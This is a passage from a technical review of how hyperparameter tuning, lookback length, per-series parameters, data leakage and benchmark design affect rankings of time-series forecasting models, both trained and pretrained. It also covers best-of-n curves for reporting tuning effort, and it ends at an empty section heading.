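A dataset such as Weather contains many series, and a model can forecast each one from its own past or use all of them together. Abdelmalak and colleagues built both versions of four models and compared them on the seven standard datasets and on six chaotic systems from Gilpin's database, with 60,000 simulated steps each. The table gives the number of datasets on which each version had the lower error:

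| Model | Standard: separate | Standard: joint | Chaotic: separate | Chaotic: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| TSMixer | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Crossformer | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| TimeMixer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 7 | 6 | 18 |

In three of the 28 standard comparisons, one version lost because it ran out of memory. Abdelmalak and colleagues' reported averages favour separate treatment in 21 of the other 25.

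The ranking of models also changed on the chaotic systems. The joint version of Crossformer came first on four of the six and the joint version of TimeMixer on the other two, while DLinear came last on five. Every model had a tuned lookback on both groups of datasets, so differences in lookback policy cannot explain the change. In a chaotic system, the other variables carry information that a single series lacks, and DLinear cannot use that information or model non-linear relations.

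To measure how closely the series are related, Abdelmalak and colleagues used Granger causality tests, which ask whether the past of one series helps a linear model predict another. Let $S_1$ be the squared error of a regression on the last $L$ values of the series itself, and $S_2$ the squared error after adding the last $L$ values of the other series. With $N$ observations and $k$ coefficients in the larger regression,

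$$F=\frac{(S_1-S_2)/L}{S_2/(N-k)}$$

An $F$ near 1 means the other series helped about as much as random numbers would. With 96 lags, the average $F$ was 1.4 on the standard datasets and 88.5 on the chaotic systems. With 192 lags, it fell to 1.2 and 35.3. Abdelmalak and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that longer lookbacks favour separate models, but $F$ would fall anyway if only the other series' most recent values were useful, because doubling $L$ would then add useless coefficients and at least halve $F$.

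The lookbacks that the search selected are better evidence. The search chose 96 steps for separate models only 11 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected if all five lookbacks were equally likely. For joint models, it chose 96 or 192 steps 55 percent of the time, compared with an expected 40 percent. Fixing the lookback at 96 therefore puts separate models at a disadvantage, although the search favored short windows only modestly for joint models.

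### Forty trials and no consistent winner

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a different conclusion about PatchTST. They noticed that new models tend to win most comparisons in the papers that introduce them. PatchTST won 87.5 percent of its MSE comparisons, TimeMixer won 93.8 percent, and TimeXer, a transformer with separate stages for time and for relations between series, won 85.7 percent. These models cannot all be the best, so Brigato and colleagues tuned all three, along with DLinear and iTransformer, under one protocol on 14 datasets, including brain recordings, air quality and pedestrian counts.

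Each search had 40 trials and covered the lookback (96 to 512 steps), the learning rate, the model's width and its number of layers. The software stopped unpromising trials early. Brigato and colleagues then took the setting with the lowest validation error and trained it with three seeds. They report over 3,500 trained networks, which suggests one search per model and dataset (2,800 trials, plus 840 final runs) rather than one for each horizon. If so, each model used the same lookback for all four horizons on a given dataset.

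| Model | Average rank by MSE | Average MSE |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 2.93 | 0.738 |
| iTransformer | 2.93 | 0.570 |
| TimeXer | 2.93 | 0.712 |
| TimeMixer | 3.00 | 2,408 |
| DLinear | 3.21 | 0.797 |

TimeMixer's very large average error comes from exchange-rate runs that failed to converge. Its rank is also slightly uncertain because the published table gives it identical errors on ETTm2 and Electricity, probably by mistake.

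The models' average ranks differ from 3 by less than the 0.38 or so that would be typical if the order of the models on each dataset were random. Brigato and colleagues then built a sixth model, iPatch, by combining ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best average rank of the six, but a Friedman test, which checks whether ranks differ more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.95. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extends the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks and again finds that small changes in the set-up change which model appears best.

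Fourteen datasets are too few to show that the models are equally good. In a head-to-head comparison, a model needs about 11 wins out of 14 for statistical significance. A model that was truly better on 65 percent of datasets would win that many only 22 percent of the time.

The results for PatchTST and DLinear are more consistent than the average ranks suggest. The table shows how much lower PatchTST's average MSE was in each of the three studies, on the six datasets they share:

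| Dataset | Nie and colleagues | Abdelmalak and colleagues | Brigato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1% | 0% | 13% |
| ETTh2 | 23% | 28% | 22% |
| ETTm1 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| ETTm2 | 4% | 11% | −3% |
| Electricity | 3% | 2% | −1% |
| Weather | 7% | 15% | 8% |

PatchTST did better than DLinear in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though often by very little. On the eight other datasets in the study by Brigato and colleagues, each model did better on four. PatchTST's advantage therefore seems real on the standard datasets once both models have long enough inputs, but it may not extend to other data.

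### How one dataset or horizon can change the winner

iTransformer had the lowest average MSE, at 0.57 against 0.71 for the runner-up. Almost all of that lead came from MotorImagery, a dataset of brain signals, where its error was 1.69 and every other model's was at least 3.6. Without MotorImagery, the four models that converged on every dataset had averages between 0.48 and 0.51.

Brigato and colleagues also took six of the datasets and left out one horizon at a time. TimeXer had the lowest average error when the 96-step or 192-step horizon was left out, DLinear when the 336-step one was, and iTransformer when the 720-step one was. The differences between the top two models were mostly tiny, but DLinear led by more. The published averages imply that its error was about 0.68 at 336 steps and 0.47 at 720. Since forecasts normally get worse as the horizon grows, DLinear probably had an unusually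 bad result on one dataset at 336 steps, and leaving out that horizon removed the result from its average.

The way authors group datasets can have a similar effect. Brigato and colleagues point out that iTransformer won 33.3 percent of the comparisons in its own paper when each dataset and horizon counted separately, but 71.4 percent after its developers averaged over horizons and merged the four ETT datasets into one.

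### What tuning did to DLinear and to a public benchmark

Brigato and colleagues illustrate the effect of tuning with DLinear's error on Weather at the 96-step horizon. Papers that gave every model the same settings, including a lookback of 96, reported an MSE of about 0.196. Papers that used a longer or tuned lookback reported 0.176. In Brigato and colleagues' own experiments, tuning lowered the MSE by 15 percent, from 0.198 to 0.168. FEDformer's published error on this task was 0.217, so DLinear would have beaten it even with a 96-step lookback, but the longer lookback roughly doubled DLinear's lead.

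The paper that introduced TimesNet set all lookback windows to 96 for fairness, even though Zeng and colleagues had already reported that linear models underfit with short inputs. Brigato and colleagues cite this as an attempt at fairness that put a baseline at a known disadvantage.

TSLib, a widely used benchmark and code library, tested its models both with shared settings and after a search for each model. Brigato and colleagues give its average MSE for the top three:

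| Model | Shared settings | After search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.342 | 0.317 | 7% |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 | 16% |
| PatchTST | 0.373 | 0.305 | 18% |

iTransformer went from first to third and PatchTST from third to first. The reversal fits the finding that PatchTST needs a long lookback and that joint models such as iTransformer manage better with a short one. But according to Brigato and colleagues, TSLib gives no details of the lookbacks, the horizons or the search, so the change could also come from other hyperparameters.

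Two other benchmarks let the lookback vary. TFB, with 22 methods, uses lookbacks of 96 to 512 steps on its longer datasets with many series, and keeps the best of up to eight settings per method. On single series it fixes the lookback at 1.25 times the horizon. BasicTS+, with 28 models, keeps the best of four lookbacks for long-horizon models. It also tunes the learning rate and batch size until each model does at least as well as in its original paper. That rule would have flagged the weak DLinear results in the 20-trial searches, but it also preserves the advantage of any model that was tuned more thoroughly in its original paper.

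Both benchmarks offer advice on which kind of model suits which data, such as using joint models only when the series are strongly related. Brigato and colleagues tested this advice by comparing PatchTST with iTransformer and found that neither did better as the series became more similar. The apparent conflict with the results on chaotic systems may come from differences in study design. Abdelmalak and colleagues compared two versions of the same model on systems whose equations link the variables, whereas Brigato and colleagues compared two different models and measured how much the series move together, which does not show whether the past of one helps to predict another.

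### Is tuning the main problem?

Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that uneven tuning misleads but argue that a deeper fault of benchmarks is that papers credit a model's accuracy to its architecture when it may come from design choices treated as implementation details. One such choice is whether all series share the same parameters or each also has some of its own. Per-series parameters let a model learn, for example, that one customer uses electricity mostly at night, but the model cannot directly forecast a new customer for whom it has no such parameters.

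Some papers never mention this choice. Moretti and colleagues found per-series parameters in TimeMixer's code, in the step that rescales the inputs. iTransformer has none. They tested both models with and without such parameters, at a lookback of 96 and a horizon of 96:

| Dataset | TimeMixer with | TimeMixer without | iTransformer with | iTransformer without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.151 | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.154 |
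| Weather | 0.164 | 0.178 | 0.154 | 0.170 |

In their original designs, TimeMixer, which has per-series parameters, beats iTransformer, which does not, on both datasets. When both models have per-series parameters, or neither does, iTransformer wins by 4 to 14 percent. Tuning the lookback window or learning rate would not reveal this reversal, because an ordinary comparison does not search over whether to use per-series parameters.

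Per-series parameters do not always help. On Traffic they raised the error of a plain transformer and of iTransformer by 6 percent each, and on solar power data the effect varied by model. The plain transformer, which Moretti and colleagues assembled from standard parts, had the lowest error of the four models tested on three of the four datasets. This supports their view that specialised architectures add less than the papers introducing them claim.

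Preprocessing is another such choice. In the ETTh1 results at the start of this section, NLinear's subtraction of the last value cut the plain linear model's error at a horizon of 720 steps from 0.624 to 0.440, enough to move it from behind FEDformer to ahead. Both linear models used a lookback of 336.

The published figures allow a rough comparison of how much the different choices matter. All the changes below are for a horizon of 96 steps:

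| Change | Electricity | Traffic | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST's lookback from 96 to 336 | −25% | −23% | −15% |
| Adding per-series parameters (range over four models) | −3% to −16% | 0% to +6% | −6% to −14% |
| Replacing DLinear with PatchTST, both at 336 | −7% | −10% | −14% |

On these three datasets, changing PatchTST's lookback mattered more than switching between the PatchTST and DLinear architectures, though on Weather the two effects were nearly the same size. Per-series parameters usually mattered less than the lookback but could still matter more than the choice between two architectures. The effects of lookback and per-series parameters may also overlap. Moretti and colleagues measured the effect of per-series parameters with a lookback of 96, and a longer window might itself help identify the customer, leaving less for those parameters to add.

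Even a large effect on error changes a ranking only if it differs between models. Choosing among six lookbacks reduced FEDformer's error by about 5 percent, so fixing the lookback at 96 did it little harm. Under the same rule, PatchTST would have lost its lead over DLinear. The lookback is therefore the first thing to check when a recent model that treats series separately loses with a lookback of 96 steps. If every model has been tuned thoroughly and a gap of only a few percent remains, per-series parameters and preprocessing are more likely explanations.

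## How should tuned models be compared with pretrained ones?

The developer of a pretrained forecaster has already used a great deal of data, computing time and experimentation to build it. A tuning budget that counts only the user's trials leaves this out and may be zero. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a Google model with 330 million parameters that trained on more than a trillion real and synthetic time points, about 57 million times as many as the grid operator has.

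Whether to count the developer's effort depends on the purpose of the comparison, as does the choice of budget. A user who won't tune any models wants the one that forecasts best as delivered, however much effort went into building it. A user with the time and hardware for tuning can treat a pretrained model as one more candidate and score it on the validation data alongside the tuned models. A researcher who asks which design is better has a harder task, because the competing models then need the same training data and the same effort.

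Few comparisons come close to answering the researcher's question. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) gives indirect evidence from a pretrained transformer of standard design. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, the model's error (MASE) was 1.3 percent higher than that of Amazon's pretrained model, Chronos-2, and 0.3 percent higher than that of Google's TimesFM-2.5. The confidence intervals for both differences included zero. This suggests that the special features of the other two architectures add little, but differences in training data could be hiding an advantage.

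### Has the model already seen the test data?

The developer's effort does matter to every user if the training data overlapped with the test data, because the score then overstates how well the model will forecast new series. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), drawing on *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), describes two forms of this leakage. It is direct when the same public dataset is used for both training and testing, and indirect when the model is trained on series related to the test series. For example, a model might be trained on a neighbouring region's electricity demand during the grid operator's test period. The training data would not include the operator's own series, but the model's parameters may reflect a heat wave that affected both regions.

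Papers disagree about how much leakage affects GIFT-Eval. *TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño et al., 2026) states that every pretrained model assessed on GIFT-Eval, except Moirai 2, had some of the test data in its training data. *Chronos-2* (2025) reports that the model's training data exclude the test portion of every GIFT-Eval task, at every sampling frequency, but partly overlap with the training portions of some datasets. This overlap gives Chronos-2 no unfair advantage over a model trained on the same dataset, which uses that portion too, but it means that some of the "new" series were not entirely new to Chronos-2.

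### What can a carefully tuned linear model beat?

Pretrained models are often compared with simple baselines that have had little tuning. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that carefully tuned ordinary linear regression beat the pretrained model Chronos Base and many neural networks, including iTransformer, on GIFT-Eval. It argues that baselines such as DLinear and the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season's values, are too easy to beat. It also recommends adding more non-linear datasets, since a benchmark on which linear regression does this well may not reward the abilities of larger models.

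However, Chronos Base is an old baseline. On TempusBench's single-series tasks, it had the lower mean absolute error in 56 percent of its pairwise comparisons with other models, compared with 75 percent for the leader, TiRex. These tasks differ from GIFT-Eval's, but a model that narrowly beats Chronos Base could still be far behind the current leaders.

Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026), in *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, took the tuning of linear models further. They used ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. With the input windows as the rows of $X$ and the targets as the rows of $Y$, the best weights are

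$$W_\lambda=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y=U(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}U^\top X^\top Y$$

where $X^\top X=U\Lambda U^\top$ is an eigendecomposition. The decomposition does not depend on $\lambda$, so after computing it once, a forecaster can try 50 penalties for little more than the cost of one. A new lookback changes $X$ and needs a new decomposition. Counting trials therefore says very little about the cost of tuning this model. Solving for the weights exactly can also improve the forecasts. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, showed that several popular linear forecasters are equivalent to plain linear regression, and that the exact solution forecast better in 72 percent of their test settings.

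Huang, Xu and Darlow searched over the lookback, the penalty, the rescaling of the input and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) on eight standard long-horizon datasets. The best lookback differed between series and did not always grow with the horizon. They summarised the relation between lookback and horizon as a power law, with exponents from 0.46 on ETTm2 to −0.19 on Traffic and on exchange rates. Under this fit, raising the horizon from 96 to 720 steps makes the best lookback about 2.5 times as long on ETTm2 and about a third shorter on Traffic and exchange rates.

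The search almost always selected rescaling each input by the statistics of its most recent part instead of the whole window. For instance, a grid operator with an eight-week lookback might subtract only the last week's average, so that the forecast starts from the current level of demand. Series in the same dataset often needed different settings, and the best degree of sharing ranged from one model for all series to a separate model for each.

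The tuned models beat earlier linear forecasters on most combinations of dataset and horizon, and beat transformers, feedforward networks and convolutional networks on six of the eight datasets. Their mean squared error was 0.141 on Weather and 0.369 on ETTh1. Judging by their size, these figures are probably for the 96-step horizon. If so, the Weather error is 16 percent below the 0.168 that Brigato and colleagues got by tuning DLinear, while the ETTh1 error is less than 2 percent below that of Zeng and colleagues' plain linear model. Tuning the preprocessing would then have helped far more on Weather than on ETTh1. Beating networks trained on the same dataset doesn't directly show how the tuned models compare with pretrained ones.

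*Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?* compares pretrained models with a simple model trained on each dataset. It compresses the input by principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation, and then trains a linear forecaster on them. The results were competitive with leading pretrained models. This low-effort alternative is worth trying for users who can spend a weekend on it, but it isn't an option for those who won't train a model at all.

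### Two benchmarks with opposite winners

QuitoBench and TempusBench both tune the models that need training and use data chosen to avoid leakage, but their results differ on which kind of model is better.

Xue and colleagues built QuitoBench from the traffic of applications run by Alipay, a payment platform. The data had never been public, which rules out direct leakage. They also consider indirect leakage ruled out, though a public series from the same weeks might reflect the same holidays. They tuned five neural networks on validation data, separately for each combination of lookback, horizon and forecasting mode, and averaged the test results over three seeds. They did not train the pretrained models further.

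| Model | Kind | Average rank | Average MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossformer | Trained | 2.86 | 0.279 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 3.36 | 0.314 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 4.21 | 0.319 |
| PatchTST | Trained | 4.35 | 0.299 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 4.36 | 0.322 |
| iTransformer | Trained | 4.67 | 0.301 |
| TSMixer | Trained | 5.51 | 0.311 |
| DLinear | Trained | 7.26 | 0.369 |

Crossformer has about a million parameters and Chronos-2 has about 100 million. The overall ranking averages over lookbacks of 96, 576 and 1,024 steps, but the trained networks led at 96 steps and the pretrained models led at the two longer ones. Someone with a thousand steps of history has no reason to give Chronos-2 only 96, so the overall ranking is a poor guide for that user. Xue and colleagues recommend Crossformer for short inputs and Chronos-2 for long ones, especially if the series is strongly seasonal.

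With the same lookback, a trained network has more information about a series than a pretrained model does. The network has learned from the whole training period, so its parameters can store what a typical day of application traffic looks like. The pretrained model gets information about the new series only from its input, and a lookback of 96 ten-minute readings covers 16 hours, which leaves out most of the history.

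The validation period for the ten-minute series is also short, at 518 steps per series. With a horizon of 512, this allows only seven forecast origins, all covering nearly the same three and a half days. The settings are chosen using hundreds of series, but these share the same few days, so a longer validation period might have led to better settings for the trained networks.

Goktas and colleagues collected 73 new datasets for TempusBench and compared 53 models. They tuned every model with hyperparameters using the same search, which fits all the listed combinations in a series of rolling windows and keeps the one with the lowest mean absolute error on the validation segments. Pretrained models still took the top 21 places on single series. The best model without pretraining, N-HiTS, won 56 percent of its match-ups on mean absolute error, compared with 36 percent for XGBoost and 29 percent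 for the seasonal naive forecast.

The amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. QuitoBench trained its networks on 7.7 million time steps from closely related services. TempusBench trains each model on the past data inside a rolling window, with context lengths from 12 to 2,048 steps. However well it is tuned, a network with little training data is at a disadvantage against a pretrained one.

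A model can still run incorrectly under a shared tuning procedure. Sundial, a pretrained model, won only 3 percent of its match-ups on single series, far fewer than the seasonal naive forecast. N-HiTS won 55 percent on tasks with several related series but 8 percent on tasks with additional explanatory inputs. Gaps this large look more like problems with the software or its settings than real differences in accuracy.

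### Who leads GIFT-Eval?

GIFT-Eval supplies training, validation and test data for each dataset, according to its creator, Salesforce. This allows tuning, but Goktas and colleagues say the benchmark has no standard procedure for it. GIFT-Eval's original baselines include eight trained networks, among them PatchTST, DLinear, TFT and iTransformer, according to *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026).

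The leading entries on the leaderboard are now pretrained, and which one ranks first depends on which entries are counted. IBM Research announced that its FlowState model ranked first for point forecasts among pretrained models that are replicable and have no leakage. A different IBM model ranked first for probabilistic forecasts, in a category that also excluded "agentic" systems. In July 2026, *RacineCast-1* ranked first on both of the leaderboard's main measures without training a model of its own, by averaging forecasts from four existing pretrained systems with weights of 55, 20, 20 and 5 percent. At the end of August, Jain and Sen reported that TimesFM-3 ranked first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval and two other benchmarks, so it is unclear whether it also beats such blends.

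The blend shows how selection can happen on the developer's side. Its developers fixed the weights before any test evaluation, but they published one of 28 candidate blends. If they picked it by its test score, some of its lead is luck. With 28 equally good and independent candidates, the best score would be about two standard deviations better than the true value. Blends of similar models have nearly the same errors, though, and if those errors have a correlation of 0.99, the expected gain from luck falls to 0.2 standard deviations. The developers released the results of all 28, so others can check. Most developers of pretrained models do not list the versions they abandoned, so users cannot tell how many there were.

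Pretrained models have also improved quickly, so how a trained model ranks depends on which generation it is compared with. *Chronos-2* (2026), a newer paper on Amazon's model, reports results on a collection of datasets called Chronos Benchmark II. The skill score is the percentage by which a model's error falls below that of the seasonal naive forecast, using a geometric mean over tasks. For probabilistic forecasts, it was 46.6 for Chronos-2, 39.3 for the older Chronos-Bolt and 36.2 for TFT, a trained transformer. TFT had a slightly higher win rate than Chronos-Bolt (57.9 against 56.5 percent), but all the newer pretrained models beat TFT on both measures. The intervals are wide, from 25 to 47 for TFT's skill score and from 36 to 56 for Chronos-2's.

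### Context length and fine-tuning

Running a pretrained model "as delivered" still involves choices, most clearly the context length, which is the amount of recent history the model receives. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on simulated series with contexts from 96 to 2,048 steps. The longest context gave a lower error than the shortest in all 36 combinations of model, type of series and rescaling method.

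Giving a pretrained model more history stops helping at some point. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) tested nine pretrained architectures with increasingly long inputs on ten tasks, each with at least 50,000 time steps. No model scored better overall beyond its training context length than at or below it, and eight of the nine scored worse. Some individual tasks did benefit from a longer input. A sensible search would therefore try several lengths up to the training context length and choose by validation error. This takes little compute because the model does not have to be retrained. With six lengths and four origins, the grid operator would need 24 forecasts.

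Many studies don't search over the pretrained model's settings. *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (2026) gives every trainable model a search space but runs Chronos-2 in one fixed configuration. This is a fair test of Chronos-2 as delivered, but it may underestimate how useful Chronos-2 would be to someone who could tune it on the same validation data as the other models.

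Users can also fine-tune a pretrained model by training it further on their own series. They then have to choose a learning rate, a training length and which parameters to adjust, so the tuning budget matters again. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned TimesFM-2.5 on the Alipay data, and its error was still higher than Crossformer's. TimesFM-2.5 had been trained on far more data in total, so this is some evidence that Crossformer's design suits such series, though poor fine-tuning settings could have produced the same result.

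Google Research's *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners* describes a way to avoid fine-tuning. The user adds a few related examples to the input, such as traffic on nearby highways, and a specially trained version of TimesFM then matches the accuracy of fine-tuning. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers many related methods that retrieve similar series from a database. These methods need no training by the user, but the choice of which examples to supply, and how many, can still be tuned.

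### Combining many forecasts from one model

A user can also spend computing time at the moment of forecasting. Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Forecast*, left six pretrained models unchanged and produced up to 80 candidate forecasts from each. They got the candidates in three ways:

- by altering the input, for example smoothing it or shifting it up or down;
- by adding small corrections from an extra network, trained on earlier data, to the input or the forecast;
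- by finding similar stretches of history and using what followed them.

They then compared rules for turning the candidates into one forecast, on six datasets with four horizons and three seeds, or 432 cases in all. These are the results with 80 candidates:

| Rule | Change in MSE | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble learning | −8.1% | 384 |
| Learned fixed weights | −6.4% | 420 |
| Plain average | −3.5% | 406 |
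| Single candidate with the lowest validation error | −2.6% | 240 |
| Classifier that picks a candidate | +22.8% | 73 |
| Best candidate in hindsight | −26.1% | 432 |

The number of candidates matters less than the rule. Liang and colleagues varied it from 1 to 80 and found that the gain from a larger pool depended strongly on how they combined the forecasts. Averaging is fairly safe for a mathematical reason. If candidate $Z_k$ has weight $w_k$ and expected squared error $R_k$, the combined forecast has the error

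$$R=\sum_k w_kR_k-\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\lVert Z_i-Z_j\rVert^2$$

where the last factor is the mean squared difference between two candidates. Suppose two candidates each have an error of 100 and differ by 80 in this sense. Their average has an error of 80. The combination can never be worse than the weighted average of its members, but it can be worse than the original forecast if the members are bad enough.

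Picking one candidate loses this benefit and again risks choosing one that scored best by luck. That risk is also why the 26 percent gain available in hindsight is not a realistic target. The gains were also much smaller in mean absolute error, at 1.2 percent for the learned weights, so the method mainly reduced large errors.

With most of the rules for combining forecasts, the result no longer describes the pretrained model as delivered, because the extra network and the learned weights both need training on data from the task. If a linear model is the comparison, it should also combine forecasts, for instance from several lookback lengths. Otherwise, part of the pretrained model's lead may come from averaging.

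### What live benchmarks leave unequal

In a live benchmark, models forecast values that do not exist yet, so no developer can have trained on them. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 continuously updated public datasets, covering weather, river flow, bicycle hire, cryptocurrency prices, web traffic and other subjects. It scores each model only on forecasts issued after the model joined. This also prevents anyone from using the test data to choose settings, at least until the first results come in.

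The models ranked differently than they had on older benchmarks. Leakage in the older benchmarks could cause this, but so could the change of datasets, since dropping a single dataset or horizon was enough to change the winner in the study by Brigato and colleagues. Models that join at different times are also tested on different periods, and some periods are harder to forecast.

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of leakage in another way, by building the TIME benchmark from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. They evaluated 12 models, all pretrained. Their ranking can help someone choose a pretrained model, but it doesn't show whether a tuned linear regression would have done better.

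The models without pretraining in LiveHouse-TS are lightweight statistical ones, and the benchmark fixes the context length for each dataset. For many of the more frequently sampled series, every model gets between a few minutes and a few weeks of input. A ridge regression that needs three months of history could not reach its full accuracy under this rule. If a pretrained model beats exponential smoothing by 10 percent on such a benchmark, leakage does not explain the gap, but a tuned linear model with a longer lookback might still close it.

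## How can a study show what its ranking owes to tuning?

Researchers can often work out how a ranking depends on tuning from the trials they have already run. If they tried 40 settings in a random search, they can use the scores to estimate what a search of 5 or 20 would have found. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to plot the expected best validation score against the number of trials. The paper is about language processing, but the method needs only a list of scores.

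### Best-of-n curves

Suppose a random search ran $M$ trials, with validation errors $e_{(1)}\le e_{(2)}\le\dots\le e_{(M)}$ from lowest to highest. Draw $n$ of these errors at random, with replacement, and keep the lowest. On average, the result is

$$\hat E_n=\sum_{i=1}^{M}e_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{M-i+1}{M}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{M-i}{M}\right)^{n}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the chance that all $n$ draws rank $i$-th or worse, and the second is the chance that they all rank worse than $i$-th. The difference is the chance that $e_{(i)}$ is the lowest error drawn.

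Suppose method A had errors of 10, 10, 11 and 11 in four trials, and method B had 8, 12, 14 and 16. After three draws, the weights on B's errors are 37/64, 19/64, 7/64 and 1/64, which gives an expected best of 9.97. The full curves are:

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 10.88 |
| 3 | 10.13 | 9.97 |
| 4 | 10.06 | 9.40 |

A is better for someone who will try one or two settings, and B for someone who will try three or more. Readers could not see this if a study reported only the best error of each method, 10 for A and 8 for B. Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal between two text classifiers with 50 trials each. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and a convolutional network did better with larger budgets.

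The calculation requires the score of every trial, as Teja S and colleagues point out, so a log that records only improvements in the best score is not enough.

The curves can also give an idea of how much tuning went into a published result. For a well-known question-answering model, Dodge and colleagues needed 55 random trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, before the expected score matched the published one. The original paper did not report its tuning, and Dodge and colleagues had to guess the ranges for some hyperparameters. The model's developers may have needed fewer trials if they knew which values to try.

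### Plotting hours instead of trials

A researcher can redraw a curve against computing time by multiplying each number of trials by the method's average training time. This can change which method leads. If a trial takes three hours for A and one hour for B, B has finished three trials when A finishes its first. B's expected error is then 9.97 and A's is 10.5, and A never leads.

With the times reversed, A leads until B finishes its third trial after nine hours. By then A could have run nine trials, but the researchers ran only four. The formula gives a value for nine trials, but that value cannot fall below 10, the lowest error in A's four trials. A fast method therefore needs more logged trials than a slow one for their curves to cover the same number of hours.

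Dodge and colleagues used this kind of plot to check an earlier paper's advice to leave a pretrained language model's parameters fixed instead of fine-tuning them. On one sentiment task, the advice was right for budgets between about six hours and a day. With less than two hours, it was better not to use the language model at all, and with ten days, fine-tuning was better.

### How reliable are the curves?

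Drawing with replacement can pick the same trial twice, so $n$ draws often contain fewer than $n$ different settings. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the expected best look worse than it is. They correct this by drawing without replacement, which changes the weight on $e_{(i)}$ to $\binom{M-i}{n-1}/\binom{M}{n}$. In the example above, the correction lowers the expected error after three trials from 10.13 to 10 for A and from 9.97 to 9 for B.

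B's error falls more because its settings differ more from one another, so the original formula disadvantages methods that need careful tuning. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations, with 25 trials per method, the formula ranked a simple network above a recurrent one that was actually better at 20 to 25 trials.

The original team (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that removing the bias makes the estimate noisier. With $n=M$, for instance, the corrected formula returns the lowest error in the log. In a simulation, the original formula was closer to the truth on average. When they compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 trials each, the corrected formula also picked the worse one more often. They recommend the original formula, though the classifier comparison covered only one pair of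 models.

Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, argue that if the two formulas disagree about the winner, the experiment needs a redesign, perhaps with more trials. Even agreement is not enough, because the result can depend on which trials were sampled. They compared the same two kinds of network on two samples of 25 trials. In the first sample, the recurrent network overtook the simple one after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the formula. In the second, it never did under either formula.

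The curves therefore need confidence bands. Researchers usually compute them by resampling the log many times, but no resample can contain a better score than the log's best. Tang and colleagues found that, with 50 trials, 95 percent intervals made this way contained the true value only about 70 percent of the time at $n=20$.

Lourie and colleagues derived bands that do have the stated coverage. They start from the share of the search space that is better than a given trial. For the $i$-th best of $M$ random trials, this share follows a Beta$(i,\,M+1-i)$ distribution, however the errors are distributed. For example, the best of 40 trials beats all but 2.4 percent of the space on average, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 8.8 percent. They combine such ranges for all the trials and convert them into limits on the median best error after $n$ trials. The median is easier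 to bound than the mean, because a tiny chance of an extreme score can change a mean by any amount.

A study needs about $6.25n$ trials for these bands to put a limit, at 80 percent confidence, on how good the best of $n$ trials could be. With a log of 40 trials, the bands give such a limit only for $n$ up to six.

The bands and both formulas assume that the trials are independent, as in random search. For other searches, researchers can put the finished trials into random orders and average the results. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison of two optimizers, used 10,000 random orders of 23 settings for each combination of task and training strategy. The paper notes that its averaged curve describes the finished pool, not what a new search would find, because the researchers added some settings after seeing earlier results. To measure how an adaptive search performs, researchers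 have to repeat the whole search.

### What a curve cannot correct

A best-of-n curve depends on the search space. Narrowing the ranges around good values makes any method look easy to tune, so two curves are comparable only if their ranges reflect similar prior knowledge.

A curve of validation errors is also optimistic, because it is based on the best validation score. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) had already described a remedy, which is to rank the trials by validation score but average their test scores, using the same weights. Suppose B's best trial has a validation error of 8 but a test error of 10, and every other trial in the example has equal validation and test errors. B's expected test error after three trials is then 11.13 against A's 10.13, and B never overtakes A.

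If the errors are roughly normal, the expected test error of the setting chosen from $n$ trials is

$$\mu_{\text{test}}-\rho\,\sigma_{\text{test}}\,m_n$$

where $\mu_{\text{test}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test errors over all settings, $\rho$ is the correlation between validation and test errors, and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws (1.54 for ten). With $\rho=0.5$, tuning achieves half of what it would if validation errors ranked the settings perfectly. In some of Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was close to zero. The method requires a test score for every trial, so researchers must compute these scores only after they have fixed all their choices.

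### How much variation comes from each source?

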